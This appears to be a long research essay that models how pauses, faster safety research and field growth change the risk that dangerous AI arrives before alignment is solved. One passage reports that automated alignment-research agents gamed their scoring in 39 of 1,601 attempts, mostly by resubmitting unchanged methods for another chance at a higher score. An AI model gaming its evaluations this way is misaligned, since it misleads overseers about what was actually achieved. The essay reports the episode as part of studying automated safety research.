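Even then, the slowdown has an exact equivalent in safety research, which is doubling its speed for *one* year. Let g(t) be the new date of dangerous AI that was originally due at t. If g always turns a later date into a later date, it has an inverse, and

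$$P(A > g(C)) = P(g^{-1}(A) > C)$$

So changing capability dates by g lowers the risk exactly as much as changing alignment dates by the inverse of g. For the treaty, g doubles dates up to one year and adds a year to later ones. The inverse halves dates up to two years and subtracts a year from later ones, as happens when safety researchers do two years' work in the first year. The rules for pure shifts and percentages are special cases of this equivalence.

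Some apparently permanent speedups are temporary too. Ord points out that if a speedup was going to happen anyway, whoever causes it early achieves only an advancement. He thinks this probably applies to the agricultural revolution, which happened independently in at least five parts of the world. Suppose someone builds a tool that makes safety research 10% faster, but somebody else would have built it two years later. The first builder adds a tenth of a year's work in each of those two years, so most alignment dates come 0.2 years earlier. In the invented example, this lowers R to about 71.2%, whereas a permanent 10% speedup would lower it to 67.8%.

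## What happens when the amount of safety research changes over time?

In the earlier example where alignment needed either 10 or 100 units of research, safety researchers completed 5 units every year. In practice that pace changes. The effort rate, w(t), is the amount of safety research done per year at time t. The research requirement, Q, is the unknown total that remains to be done. By time t, researchers have finished

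$$W(t) = \int_0^t w(u)\, du$$

and A is the date when W reaches Q. Catastrophe happens if W is still short of Q when dangerous AI arrives, so

$$R = P(Q > W(C))$$

As long as some research is always going on, this is the same risk as before.

A one-year delay of dangerous AI changes the bad condition to Q > W(C + 1). If the research programme had instead started a year earlier, with the same staff at each stage, it would have finished W(t + 1) units by any date t, so the bad condition would again be Q > W(C + 1). The delay and the earlier start are therefore equivalent whether research effort rises, falls or changes irregularly.

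The same isn't true of amounts of work. A grant that pays for x extra units today changes the condition to Q > W(C) + x. That matches a year of delay only if researchers would do x units in the extra year, whenever that year falls. They would if effort were constant, but in a growing field they do more work in later years.

### A growing field

Suppose, purely for illustration, that effort starts at 100 units a year and grows at a continuous rate of 20%. Then

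$$w(t) = 100\,e^{0.2t}, \qquad W(t) = 500\left(e^{0.2t} - 1\right)$$

and the field is about 22% larger each year. Real growth has been similar. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (2025) fitted a curve to staff numbers at technical AI safety organisations and found growth of 21% a year, with about 600 full-time staff by 2025. (This misses people who do safety research at organisations that don't call themselves AI safety organisations, such as many university groups.)

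Researchers in the example do 111 units of work in the first year and 1,160 in the first six. If dangerous AI was due in year 6 and a treaty delays it to year 7, they do another 368 units before the deadline. Someone who valued the extra year at today's rate of work would count only 100 units.

In a growing field, starting the same research schedule a year earlier adds 368 units by year 6. A one-year delay adds the same amount, because both changes only shift the schedule by a year relative to the deadline. With the earlier start, 111 of the units come from the additional first year and 257 from having a field that is 22% larger in every year after that.

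A one-off grant for 100 units of work today does much less. If alignment was due in year 9, the field will by then be doing about 600 units a year, so the extra 100 units replace only its last two months of work. The alignment date comes forward by 0.17 years. At constant effort it would come forward by a full year. For any small addition, the rule is

$$\text{years saved} \approx \frac{\text{extra work finished by the alignment date}}{\text{effort rate at the alignment date}}$$

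The table gives the exact savings for several alignment dates. The requirement is different for the constant and growing fields because a growing field gets more done by the same date.

| Alignment was due in | 100 units today, growing field | 10% more effort forever, constant field | 10% more effort forever, growing field |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 0.72 years | 0.18 years | 0.15 years |
| 5 years | 0.38 years | 0.45 years | 0.30 years |
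| 9 years | 0.17 years | 0.82 years | 0.39 years |
| 20 years | 0.02 years | 1.82 years | 0.47 years |

A fixed amount of work done today helps most if alignment is nearly finished, and hardly at all if it is 20 years off. In the invented bell-curve example, if the field grows at this rate, the 100 units lower R from 72.6% to 70.7%, while a one-year shift lowers it to 65.5%.

The arithmetic favours spending on the growth of the field over buying research directly. Ord made this case in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, a 2014 essay for the Global Priorities Project. He thought an hour spent early on recruiting people to the cause might well produce a hundred hours of work later, until the people who are easy to reach have all joined. He also thought early research suffers from "nearsightedness", because researchers can't yet see which problems will matter, so early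 work on a specific risk could be worth less than a tenth of the same work done later. If the 100 units in the example lose nine-tenths of their value this way, they bring alignment forward by about six days.

Ord allows exceptions for early research that shows where to look, or that makes the subject respectable enough to attract academics. In the model, such research adds to the total and also raises the later rate of effort.

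### Why percentage boosts shrink in a growing field

The earlier result for percentage speedups holds at constant effort, where a permanent 10% boost brings alignment forward from year 9 to year 8.18. In the growing field, the same boost saves only 0.39 years, because the field does most of the work near the end, when it is already working quickly.

There is also a ceiling. However distant the alignment date, a permanent 10% boost in a field growing at 20% can't save more than

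$$\frac{\ln 1.1}{0.2} \approx 0.48 \text{ years}$$

which is how long the field takes to grow by 10% anyway. Far from today, being 10% larger is the same as being half a year ahead of schedule. So a percentage boost in a fast-growing field behaves almost like a fixed shift, and the value of the boost no longer depends much on how long one's timelines are. In the invented example it lowers R to about 70.2%, compared with 67.8% when the boost shortens the whole timeline.

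The same ceiling applies to capability research. A commenter on *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* estimated from company headcounts and paper counts that the capabilities field is growing by about 30–40% a year. If all the effort that goes into dangerous AI grew by 35% a year, a permanent 10% cut in that effort would delay it by at most 0.35 years, or about four months. Adding 10% to a safety field that grows by 21% a year would save up to half a year. These figures are rough because headcount leaves out computing power.

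### Do workers, productivity and time simply multiply?

Some people in the debate over buying time use a simpler model, in which the research finished before dangerous AI arrives equals the number of workers times their productivity times the years available. A 1% increase in any of the three therefore has the same effect. They reason that in a field of 300 alignment researchers, the average one does about 0.3% of the year's work, so someone who instead spends the year trying to slow AI down breaks even by delaying it by 0.3% of a year, or roughly one day.

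The one-day rule is correct if effort is constant and output is proportional to headcount. In the growing field, with dangerous AI due in year 6, 1% more workers throughout means 1% more research, but 1% more time means 1.7% more, because the added time comes when the field is largest. If effort were shrinking at a continuous rate of 20% a year, 1% more time would add only about 0.5% more research. The rule therefore underestimates the value of delay in a growing field and overestimates it in a shrinking one.

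Output probably isn't proportional to headcount either. Cook and Corlouer used the equation

$$\frac{dK}{dt} = x^{0.3} K^{\alpha} - 0.03K$$

where K is the stock of research and x is spending on it. The exponent 0.3 means that doubling the spending makes new research appear only 1.23 times as fast. It is Cook's own guess, with a 90% range from 0.1 to 0.6. The last term makes old research go stale by about 3% a year.

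If we ignore staleness, set α to zero and assume that alignment would be solved in nine years at constant spending, doubling the budget saves 1.7 years with this exponent, compared with 4.5 years if returns were proportional. Saving one year requires about 48% more spending.

Diminishing returns also remove much of the difference between early and late years in the growth example. If spending grows at 20% a year, research output grows at only 6%. Moving the deadline from year 6 to year 7 then adds 148 units of research, compared with 103 in the first year, whereas the growth example gave 368 and 111. The growth example describes the real field only if doubling the staff doubles the research, and headcounts don't measure that.

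The exponent α describes how existing research affects further research. A positive α means earlier work breaks the problem into parts that more people can tackle at once, while a negative α means progress increasingly depends on a few problems that few people can solve. Cook and Corlouer couldn't tell which effect was stronger, so they set α to zero. When they tried 0.5 and −0.5, the best strategy in both cases was to spend faster than with α at zero, and the result for −0.5 surprised them.

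A single exponent may overstate how much very large research teams can accomplish. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses an economic growth model in which technological progress depends on the number of researchers raised to a fixed power. It adds that a rapidly growing population of AI researchers might do the most easily divided tasks first. The remaining tasks would be harder and harder to divide, so each doubling would help less than the one before.

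### Work that has to happen in sequence

At the extreme, some work can't be divided among people. The critics mentioned earlier, who object to setting alignment gains against capability gains, rely on a toy model that one of them published in 2022. In the model, AGI is 26 years away and aligning it takes 1,000 person-years of research. Of these, 900 come in five-year chunks that can be done in parallel, so 180 people could finish them in five years. (The model's creator adds that, more realistically, it would take 1,800 people ten years, with a tenth of them doing the job correctly half the time.) The other 100 person-years come in four chunks that each take 25 years, however many people are available.

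If the four long chunks start today and run in parallel, alignment arrives in 25 years at the earliest, a year before AGI. Finishing the 900 person-years of divisible work by then takes 36 competent people, and hiring more doesn't make alignment arrive sooner. But bringing AGI forward by two years puts it at year 24, before the long chunks are done, which is fatal even if the project that caused the speedup also finished all the divisible work.

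In general, with a divisible part and a serial part, the alignment date is the later of two dates:

$$A = \max(A_{\text{parallel}},\, A_{\text{serial}})$$

Adding people helps only in outcomes where the divisible part would have finished last. With just 30 people, for example, the divisible part would take 30 years, and hiring more would help a great deal until there were 36.

The toy model is consistent with the equivalence between the dates, but it shows that years can't be inferred from the amount of work alone. A project that advances alignment by two units for every unit of capability has a positive net shift only if the alignment work brings A forward. In the toy model, AGI arrives two years sooner and alignment isn't accelerated at all, so the net shift is −2 years.

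The model's creator thinks that real alignment work includes both research that can be done in parallel and research that can't. Many people could study the behaviour of an artificial mind at the same time. Finding the right concepts for thinking about minds is harder to speed up by adding people, on this view, because a field often builds on slightly wrong concepts until a new generation, trained in them, finds better ones. The creator cites general relativity as one example, arguing that more physicists could not have replaced the years Einstein spent rethinking the subject.

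The same critic has also claimed that alignment researchers don't "stack", meaning that four times as many skilled people don't finish in a quarter of the time, because each newcomer with a real vision starts a separate line of work. How much this matters depends on what a line of work needs to succeed. Suppose each line would take 20 years on average, with a standard deviation of 5, and one success is enough. Four independent lines would bring the expected first success forward to about 15 years, whereas four perfectly stacked teams would take five. But if each line depends on a lucky insight with a constant chance of arriving each year, four lines do cut the average wait to a quarter, even without cooperation.

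### How serial is alignment?

The toy model's conclusion depends on the 25-year chunks, and the evidence for them is thin. Ord discussed "serial depth" in his 2014 essay, comparing research to a skyscraper whose builders must finish each storey before starting the next. He called it the factor he was least certain about, and noted that examples from the business literature seemed to involve a couple of years at most. If the longest sequence of alignment work that must be done in order takes two years, it will rarely be the reason alignment is late, and adding researchers will help again. The history of mathematics and physics gives longer sequences, but those fields were small and nobody was trying to finish by a deadline.

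Several replies to the toy model dispute whether alignment needs a deep theory. One is that practical methods might be enough to align AI at about human level, which people could then use to help align its successors (whether safety research can depend on AI progress in this way is a separate problem). Another is that wartime governments have sped up engineering by spending heavily. The other side answered that alignment isn't yet an engineering problem, because nobody knows what a solution would involve even in principle. Once somebody does, many engineers could work on it in parallel. On this view, the whole schedule is longer than in the toy model, because the serial work has to come before the parallel work instead of running alongside it.

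Another reply is that the distinction is valid but may be impossible to use in practice. Researchers may learn which problems are slow only from the results of work that looked easy to divide. If so, cutting that work to concentrate on theory could leave them working step by step on the wrong problems.

Another commenter asked whether AGI has a serial part of its own. If the last step before AGI is a slow sequence of insights, then a safety project that speeds up only the divisible part of capability research doesn't bring C forward. The critic's warning therefore requires capability research to be more divisible than safety research. *Roadmap to a Roadmap* (2020) asks how one could tell that a huge, well-funded project would be enough to build AGI, and lists two features that let extra money speed up the work. Teams can try several approaches at once, and they quickly learn whether each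 one works. A step that needs long training in the physical world, for instance, limits how fast the whole project can go. Current AI development has plenty of both features. Theoretical alignment work gets much less feedback, although alignment experiments on existing models get more.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, argued in *Do Earths with slower economic growth have a better chance* (2013) that faster economic growth would speed up dangerous AI more than safety research. He expected safety research to depend more on insights that build on one another, and unsafe AI to benefit more from extra people and computing power. He would therefore have preferred a deadline in 2055 to one in 2035.

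Some commenters answered that growth speeds up everything, so a slower economy only postpones the same result. In a deadline model, they are right if growth speeds up both kinds of research equally. If it makes dangerous AI arrive 10% faster but doesn't speed up alignment research, R in the invented example rises from 72.6% to 76.8%. The dispute is therefore about how much growth speeds up serial work. One commenter thought that institutions such as peer review already turn a lot of naturally serial work into parallel work, which would bring the real situation closer to equal speedup.

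*Economic growth and parallelization of work*, a direct reply to Yudkowsky, argues that he had the effect backwards. If the population stays about the same size, growth means that each person gets more done in a lifetime. A researcher with better tools and fewer chores can take a line of thought further before someone new has to start from scratch, so growth would make research *less* parallel. This is convincing where research is limited by labour that tools can shorten, but much less so where it is limited by thinking itself. The essay concedes that growth might speed up many activities without speeding up people's ability to think and prepare.

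### A ceiling on useful effort

*Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026) treats the limit on parallel work as something that changes with technology. Trammell, an economist at the research institute Epoch AI, is writing about AI research done by AI systems. He gives the example of a factory that builds robots. No number of today's engineers could double the factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find improvements, install them and test them, probably several times over. A good simulator of the production line would let them run many tests at once. Trammell calls such tools "parallelization technology" and proposes that useful research effort is limited by whichever is scarcer, the raw inputs or the technology for dividing and recombining the work.

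This puts a ceiling on w(t) for safety research. If 600 researchers are available but the field has useful work for only 400, hiring another 600 doesn't change A. Better tools that raise the ceiling to 500 would speed up research by a quarter. A year of delay adds a full year of research at whatever the ceiling is by then.

Trammell identifies two causes of the ceiling in AI research. The first is that experiments have serial depth, because a training run contains computations that must wait for earlier ones. More chips allow more runs at once, but only faster chips or other technical advances shorten each run. The second is that researchers have to avoid repeating one another, learn from each other's results and combine them. AI researchers may be much easier to coordinate than people, since a new copy starts with everything the others know. But copies share biases, and he suggests that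 a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr.

These limits affect the capability date too. Many forecasts of very rapid AI progress assume that each doubling of the number of automated researchers speeds up progress by the same proportion, indefinitely. Trammell finds that this assumption holds if parallelization technology improves at least as fast as the supply of researchers grows. If it improves more slowly than that but faster than technology in general, progress accelerates less steeply. If it improves only enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without causing runaway acceleration. In the last two cases, C could be later than those forecasts suggest. A later C lowers R only if the same limits slow alignment less than they slow capabilities.

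Nobody has good measurements of these limits for either kind of research. Trammell proposes giving increasingly large groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, for the same length of time. The point at which extra agents mostly duplicate work would show where the ceiling is, and repeating the test with better coordination tools would show how fast the ceiling can rise. For safety research, the test would have to use an alignment problem. It would reveal little about the theoretical work that the critics consider slowest, because that work doesn't yet consist of well-defined problems.

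## Does slowing capability also slow safety research?

Pausing capability research may also delay alignment, because safety researchers study the newest AI models and increasingly use them as assistants. If alignment is delayed by as much as dangerous AI is, the pause gains nothing.

### Dates that move together

A correlation between A and C leaves the equivalence intact, but it is easy to mistake for a causal link. In the version of the invented example with a correlation of 0.5, someone who learns that dangerous AI will arrive a year later than expected should also expect a later alignment date, by

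$$0.5 \times \frac{4}{3} \approx 0.67 \text{ years}$$

A treaty that delays dangerous AI by a year wouldn't necessarily delay alignment by eight months. The eight months come from treating a late C as evidence that AI research is harder than people thought, and a treaty doesn't make research harder. If the treaty delays only C, R falls from 79.7% to 71.0%, as before. If it also delayed alignment by 0.67 years, R would fall only to 77.0%.

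Whether it would push alignment back depends on how safety researchers work, and a correlation between forecasts can't settle that.

### Pass-through and the net shift

Pass-through (p) is the fraction of a shift in one date that carries over to the other. Suppose a policy delays capability by d years and this delays alignment by pd years. Catastrophe then happens when

$$A + pd > C + d, \quad \text{that is, when} \quad D > d(1 - p)$$

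The net shift is therefore d(1 − p), and the original result is the case p = 0. These are the effects of a one-year delay in the invented example, with independent dates:

| Pass-through | Net shift (years) | Risk | Fall in risk (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 1.5 | 61.8% | 10.8 |
| 0 | 1.0 | 65.5% | 7.0 |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 68.4% | 4.1 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 71.2% | 1.3 |
| 1 | 0 | 72.6% | 0 |

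With a pass-through of 0.4, a year's delay cuts the risk by 4.1 points instead of 7.0, and it takes 20 months of delay to gain a full year of safety research. A delay would raise the risk if the pass-through were above 1, which would require a halt to do lasting damage to safety research, for example by driving researchers out of the field.

Safety work can also speed up capability. The project that brought alignment forward by 8 months and dangerous AI forward by 5 had a pass-through of 5/8. If a project brings alignment forward by a year and dangerous AI forward by 0.4 years, the net shift is 0.6 years, and R again falls by 4.1 points. A year of delay and a year of faster safety research are therefore still equal if both have the same pass-through. If delay has a pass-through of 0.4 and safety work has one of 0.1, the net shifts are 0.6 and 0.9 years, so it takes a year and a half of delay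 to match a year of faster safety research.

Both links might operate at once. A delay in capability would then slow alignment, which would slow capability a little more, and so on. With pass-throughs p and q, summing these rounds divides both net shifts by 1 − pq. If p and q are both 0.4, a year of delay or acceleration is worth 0.71 years instead of 0.6, and the two remain equal.

Pass-through can also differ across outcomes. For a small delay, the relevant pass-through is the average among near-ties, the outcomes where alignment is almost finished when dangerous AI arrives.

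### Why alignment might need frontier models

*Against racing to AGI* gives two reasons why pass-through could be high, as part of a case for racing that it rejects. Researchers need powerful systems to study, because it is often hard to tell whether results from weaker ones will carry over. Capable AI can also do alignment research itself. OpenAI once planned to build a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher and use it to align stronger systems.

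AI can already do some safety work. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) describes an agent that reduces failures such as sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) with very little human help. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) examines whether models that already help build their successors can help alignment researchers as much.

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) reported a larger test. Teams of five research agents, all running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, each worked on one of ten known failures, including deception, sycophancy and giving in to jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into ignoring its safety training). Each agent searched the literature, proposed a training method, spent about 30 minutes training a small open model with it, and received a score based on three to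 five safety benchmarks. The agents shared their results and could continue for up to 48 hours. They could not copy behaviour from a stronger model, and a method didn't count if it clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

The agents' best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score, according to Anthropic's summary. For all ten failures, the top method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. Twenty-eight people with experience in AI safety research proposed ideas for seven of the failures, with up to eight hours to develop each idea. The agents overtook the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap, while the human proposals averaged 20%.

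The comparison favours the agents because the people couldn't test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. The agents also cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting an unchanged method for another chance at a higher score.

If AI does a growing share of alignment work, holding back better models also slows that work. But safety researchers could keep using existing models during a halt, so they would lose only the improvement in their AI assistants. A second experiment by Chen and colleagues suggests that this loss may sometimes be small. They had a weaker model, Claude Sonnet 5, create training data for an early version of Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of its alignment training. Within about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 had closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. However, Sonnet 5 still needed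 the stronger model to test its fixes on.

That is a bigger obstacle for failures that nobody knows about yet. Chen and colleagues warn that some failures may be too minor in today's models for anyone to have built a benchmark for them, but become dangerous in later models. An automated researcher has no score to improve until somebody can measure the problem. Pass-through is therefore probably low for the kind of failure in this study, and higher for failures that first appear in stronger models.

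### More time with each generation

*Against racing to AGI* replies that slower development helps safety research even if the research depends on better models. As noted earlier, it argues that a race gives researchers less time with each generation of systems, so they make less progress at every capability level and less in total by the time AI becomes dangerous.

A hypothetical case shows what this means for pass-through. Suppose safety researchers do 1 unit of work a year with today's models, 2 with the next generation and 4 with the one after that. Each generation lasts two years, dangerous AI arrives in year 6, and alignment needs 17 units. Researchers have done 14 units by then and would need another nine months at their latest pace to finish. Now suppose one generation lasts a year longer.

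| Generation with the extra year | Work done before dangerous AI | Alignment date | Capability date | Pass-through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14 | 6.75 | 6 | |
| First | 15 | 7.5 | 7 | 0.75 |
| Second | 16 | 7.25 | 7 | 0.5 |
| Third | 18 | 6.75 | 7 | 0 |

The extra year adds work in every case, but only the late delay is enough to prevent the catastrophe. If the rest of the schedule simply moves back, the rule is

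$$p = 1 - \frac{\text{speed of safety research during the delay}}{\text{speed of safety research at the alignment date}}$$

A year of safety research with today's models replaces only a quarter of a year with the third generation. This supports the AI Futures Project's preference for gaining time late, when AI can help more with alignment. p therefore also depends on how steeply the usefulness of models rises. Chen and colleagues expect that harder failures may show up only when AI agents work for days at a time. That would make each experiment slow, so alignment may improve more slowly than capability. If better models speed up safety research only a little, an early delay loses little.

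If all development runs at half speed, researchers can do 28 units of work before dangerous AI arrives in year 12. Alignment arrives in year 9.25, so delaying dangerous AI by six years delays alignment by two and a half, a pass-through of 0.42. The argument in *Against racing to AGI* holds here even though most of the safety work depends on later models.

It assumes that researchers keep learning from a model they have had for a while. If two years are enough to learn everything useful from each generation, a third year adds nothing and pass-through is 1. The August study provides a hint of this. In one run, twelve agents spent a week trying to fix ten failures at once in a 72-billion-parameter model. They found their best method with 80 hours left, and 112 further submissions did no better. But a week of automated search against a single test is a poor guide to what people could learn from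 a model in a year, and I would not put pass-through near 1 on that evidence.

### When a pause speeds up safety research

A pause can also free computing power for safety research. In Gan's scenario, a company normally uses half its computing power for capability research, 5% for safety research and the rest to serve customers. If the company moves the capability half to safety during a pause, safety research runs 2.16 times as fast. If it uses both the capability and safety shares to serve customers instead, safety research runs at half speed. Both figures are based on the illustrative assumptions that half of safety progress needs no dedicated computing power and that the other half rises with the square root of safety's share.

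If safety research normally proceeds at a constant pace, the rule above gives a pass-through of 1 − 2.16 = −1.16 in the first case, so a one-year halt is worth 2.16 years. In the second case, the pass-through is 0.5 and the halt is worth half a year. In the invented example, R falls to 56.7% if safety research gets the computing power and to 69.1% if customers get it. How the freed resources are used can therefore matter more than how long the halt lasts.

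The gain is smaller if better models would have made safety research more productive anyway. In one of Gan's variants, the productivity of safety research triples by the end of the period. If alignment was due near the end, a halt at the start that moves computing power to safety then has a pass-through of about 1 − 2.16/3 = 0.28. Staff could also move to safety, though capability engineers might need months to become useful in alignment.

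Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, compares two sources of computing power for extra safety research. Taking it from customers brings the alignment date forward and leaves the capability date unchanged. Taking it from capability research also delays capability. Halving capability research's share slows capability progress to about 71% of its normal speed. Under the same assumptions about safety research, giving the freed quarter of computing power to safety speeds up safety research by about 72%.

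Both options work less well if safety research also advances capability. Suppose, for illustration, that each unit of computing power spent on safety advances capability as much as a tenth of a unit spent on capability research. Capability would then still advance at a third of its normal speed during a "pause" that moves the whole research half to safety.

### Does a year's pause delay dangerous AI by a year?

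A company that stops capability research for a year may still receive new chips, which would let it work faster when it resumes. In Gan's scenario, growth in computing power alone doubles research speed every twelve months. His 18-month period runs from AI that fully automates software engineering to AI that outperforms top experts at nearly all cognitive work.

Suppose the company pauses for the first 12 months. It misses a year of research at the slow early pace and makes up for it at the end, when research runs about 3.3 times as fast as at the start, so the missing work takes only about 5.2 months.

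For a pause of δ months that starts in month z, the delay to a milestone originally due in month T is

$$\frac{1}{\gamma} \ln\left[1 + e^{\gamma(z - T)}\left(e^{\gamma\delta} - 1\right)\right]$$

where γ is the growth rate of research speed, here (ln 2)/12 a month. The delays from a 12-month pause are:

| Dangerous AI was due in | Pause starts at once | Pause starts in month 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Month 6 | 9.3 months | none |
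| Month 15 | 6.1 months | 10.6 months |
| Month 18 | 5.2 months | 9.3 months |

A later pause delays the end of the period by more because less time remains to catch up. It also comes too late for any dangerous AI that arrives before the pause begins.

Over longer periods, catch-up can remove most of the delay. If dangerous AI is due in six years, and the effort available for capability research grows by 35% a year even during a halt, stopping that research for the coming year delays dangerous AI by only about two months.

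The d in the net-shift formula must therefore be the delay in dangerous AI, not the length of the pause. Suppose safety research runs at 60% of its normal speed throughout the 12-month pause at the start of Gan's period, then returns to normal without making up the lost work. Alignment comes 4.8 months late and dangerous AI 5.2 months late, so the pause gains about 13 days.

Gan assumes that computing power grows at the same rate whatever the rules. If companies buy fewer chips because they can't use them for research, capabilities catch up less after the pause. But companies might keep buying chips to serve customers, which a pause on research can still allow.

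### How to make the pause a pure shift

A limit on research after the pause can prevent the catch-up. Gan calls the underlying equation the replay identity:

$$x_0 e^{-G\tau} K(\tau + u) = x_0 K(u)$$

Here K is total computing power, G is its growth rate, x₀ is the share that normally goes to research, τ is the length of the pause, and u is the time since development began or resumed. The left side is the computing power research has u months after development resumes, when it gets a smaller share of a larger total. The right side is the computing power research would have had u months into the original schedule.

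In the scenario, computing power quadruples during a year's pause. To preserve the full delay after a pause at the start, a company that used half of its computing power for research must use only an eighth. Research then has the same computing power at every stage as on the original schedule, and every milestone arrives exactly 12 months late. After a six-month pause, the share would be a quarter. The limit has to stay in place for the rest of the period, because a company that returns to its old share will start to catch up.

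The limit also leaves computing power for other uses. If safety research gets all but that eighth, it runs at about 2.59 times its normal speed, although customers get none until the period ends. The policy then delays dangerous AI by a full year and brings the alignment date forward.

But spillovers matter more when the safety programme is large. If a unit of computing power used for safety again advances capability as much as a tenth of a unit used for capability research, the supposed replay runs about 30% faster than the original schedule. Inspectors would also have to limit the capability gains from safety work, and Gan notes that the two kinds of research are hard to tell apart.

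## Which interventions do not move either date?

Some policies change the risk of catastrophe without moving either date by a fixed number of years. For example, they might make an otherwise unsolvable alignment problem solvable, or help people survive a missed deadline. The invented example can show how much each effect is worth and whether only shifting a date could match it.

### Alignment that never arrives

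If people can never solve alignment, A is infinite and dangerous AI always comes first. Let u be the chance of this, and let R₀ be the risk in the outcomes where a solution exists. Then

$$R = u + (1 - u)R_0$$

With u at 20% and R₀ at 72.6%, R is 78.1%. A shift reduces only the second term, so no shift can bring R below 20%.

Suppose somebody found a way of building AI for which alignment was certainly solvable, on the same schedule as in the other outcomes. This would lower R by 5.5 points, back to 72.6%, as would a pure shift of just under a year. After a ten-year delay, R is 26.5%, and the same discovery would lower it by 18.4 points. Solvability matters more as the delay grows, because extra time doesn't help in outcomes without a solution.

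The only way to save those outcomes is never to build dangerous AI. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, finds this is the best choice in one region of his model, where the initial risk is extremely high and safety research barely reduces it. Carlsmith, in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, considers what people who think current alignment research is hopeless could do with a pause. They could give up on advanced AI, or develop ways to enhance human researchers, who would then try again. The second plan depends on u being lower for smarter researchers, though Carlsmith notes that the enhanced researchers might also eventually have to work on real AI systems.

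### Surviving a missed deadline

In the strict model, a missed deadline is always fatal. If catastrophe follows only with probability q, then

$$\text{risk} = q \times P(A > C)$$

Cutting q from 1 to 0.9 lowers the risk in the example from 72.6% to 65.3%, about as much as a one-year shift does. Cutting q to 0.5 lowers it as much as a shift of about 4.75 years.

This kind of protection also works in outcomes where alignment never arrives, so a q of 0.9 lowers the 20% floor to 18%. It becomes less valuable as other measures succeed. After a ten-year shift, cutting q by a tenth gains only 0.8 points, because few deadlines are still missed.

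Because q multiplies the value of delay and of faster alignment research equally, the two remain equivalent, but neither is worth much if q is small. If taken literally, the Metaculus forecasts described earlier, on the control problem and on extinction, imply a q of about 1% for extinction. A one-year shift in the example would then lower extinction risk by only 0.07 percentage points.

Plans to shut down or contain a system that has escaped control would lower q. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) calls for more work on adapting to AI, to complement policies that change which systems developers build.

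### Making the dates more or less certain

For a normal shortfall with mean μ and standard deviation σ,

$$R = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu}{\sigma}\right)$$

where Φ(x) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below x. Suppose governments could fix the capability date at exactly year 6, its current mean. All the remaining uncertainty would come from A, so σ would fall from 5 to 4 and R would *rise* to 77.3%. In many of the safe outcomes dangerous AI arrived unusually late, and the fixed date removes that possibility. It also removes the unusually early arrivals, but in most of those alignment would have missed year 6 as well.

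If alignment is likely to be three years early instead, the same narrowing lowers R from 27.4% to 22.7%. It has no effect when the two means are equal. Narrowing the spread is therefore like losing nine months when alignment is likely to be late, or gaining nine months when it is likely to be early.

A field that is behind schedule can therefore gain from a riskier research plan. If a gamble on unproven ideas left the mean of A at 9 years but raised its standard deviation from 4 to 6, R would fall to 67.3%, about the same as with a nine-month shift. After a six-year delay, the same gamble would raise R from 27.4% to 32.7%.

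Better forecasting changes what people know but moves neither date. A forecast that narrowed the spread from 5 years to 4 would also move the mean, up in some cases and down in others. R would still average 72.6% across those cases, so the forecast lowers the risk only if somebody acts on it.

### Raising the level at which AI becomes dangerous

How capable AI must be to cause a catastrophe depends on the world's defences. Carlsmith's earlier essay *AI for AI safety* describes a "sweet spot" in which AI can greatly improve safety work but can't yet disempower humanity, given the countermeasures in place. Better countermeasures widen this sweet spot and let safety researchers use stronger models before the deadline, which might bring A forward too.

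Let K(t) be the capability of the best AI at time t, and L the level at which it becomes dangerous. Raising L by ΔL delays C by

$$K^{-1}(L + \Delta L) - K^{-1}(L)$$

which is the time AI takes to cross the gap. If capability rises by v units a year in every outcome, the delay is always ΔL/v. Defences that AI needs one more year to overcome are then worth exactly a year of faster alignment research, and R falls to 65.5%.

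If progress is steady but nobody knows how fast, raising the bar by 10%, measured from today's capability, makes dangerous AI take 10% longer to arrive. The delay is therefore longer if progress is slow, and this proportional change lowers R to 67.8%.

Accelerating progress makes defences less valuable. Suppose the pace of AI progress grows continuously at 20% a year, and better defences add a gap that would take one year to cross at today's pace. Crossing that gap takes about seven and a half months if AI would have reached the old threshold in year 2, and about three and a half months if it would have done so in year 6. R falls by about 1.8 points instead of 7.0.

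Defences may still be more practical when many companies can build advanced AI. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* argues that controlling which systems exist gets harder as the number of developers grows, and that such control also blocks useful applications. It divides adaptation into measures that avoid harmful uses, defend against them or remedy the damage. The first two mostly raise L, while remedies mostly lower q.

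### Delaying only if alignment is late

An unconditional delay costs a year even if researchers finished alignment long before. Suppose instead that developers stop just short of dangerous AI and check whether alignment is ready. If it is, they carry on. If it isn't, they wait until it is, for at most d years. Catastrophe then happens exactly when

$$A > C + d$$

which is the same condition as for an unconditional delay of d years. The conditional delay costs no time in outcomes where alignment was already finished, and it ends early when researchers finish during the pause. In the invented example:

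| Longest delay | Risk | Average time lost, unconditional | Average time lost, conditional |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 65.5% | 1 year | 0.7 years |
| 3 years | 50.0% | 3 years | 1.8 years |
| 5 years | 34.5% | 5 years | 2.7 years |
| 10 years | 8.1% | 10 years | 3.7 years |
| No limit | 0% | | 3.8 years |

Raising the limit from five years to ten adds only one year to the average delay, because most pauses would have ended by then. An unlimited pause can last much longer than its average, though, and in one outcome in ten it would last more than nine years.

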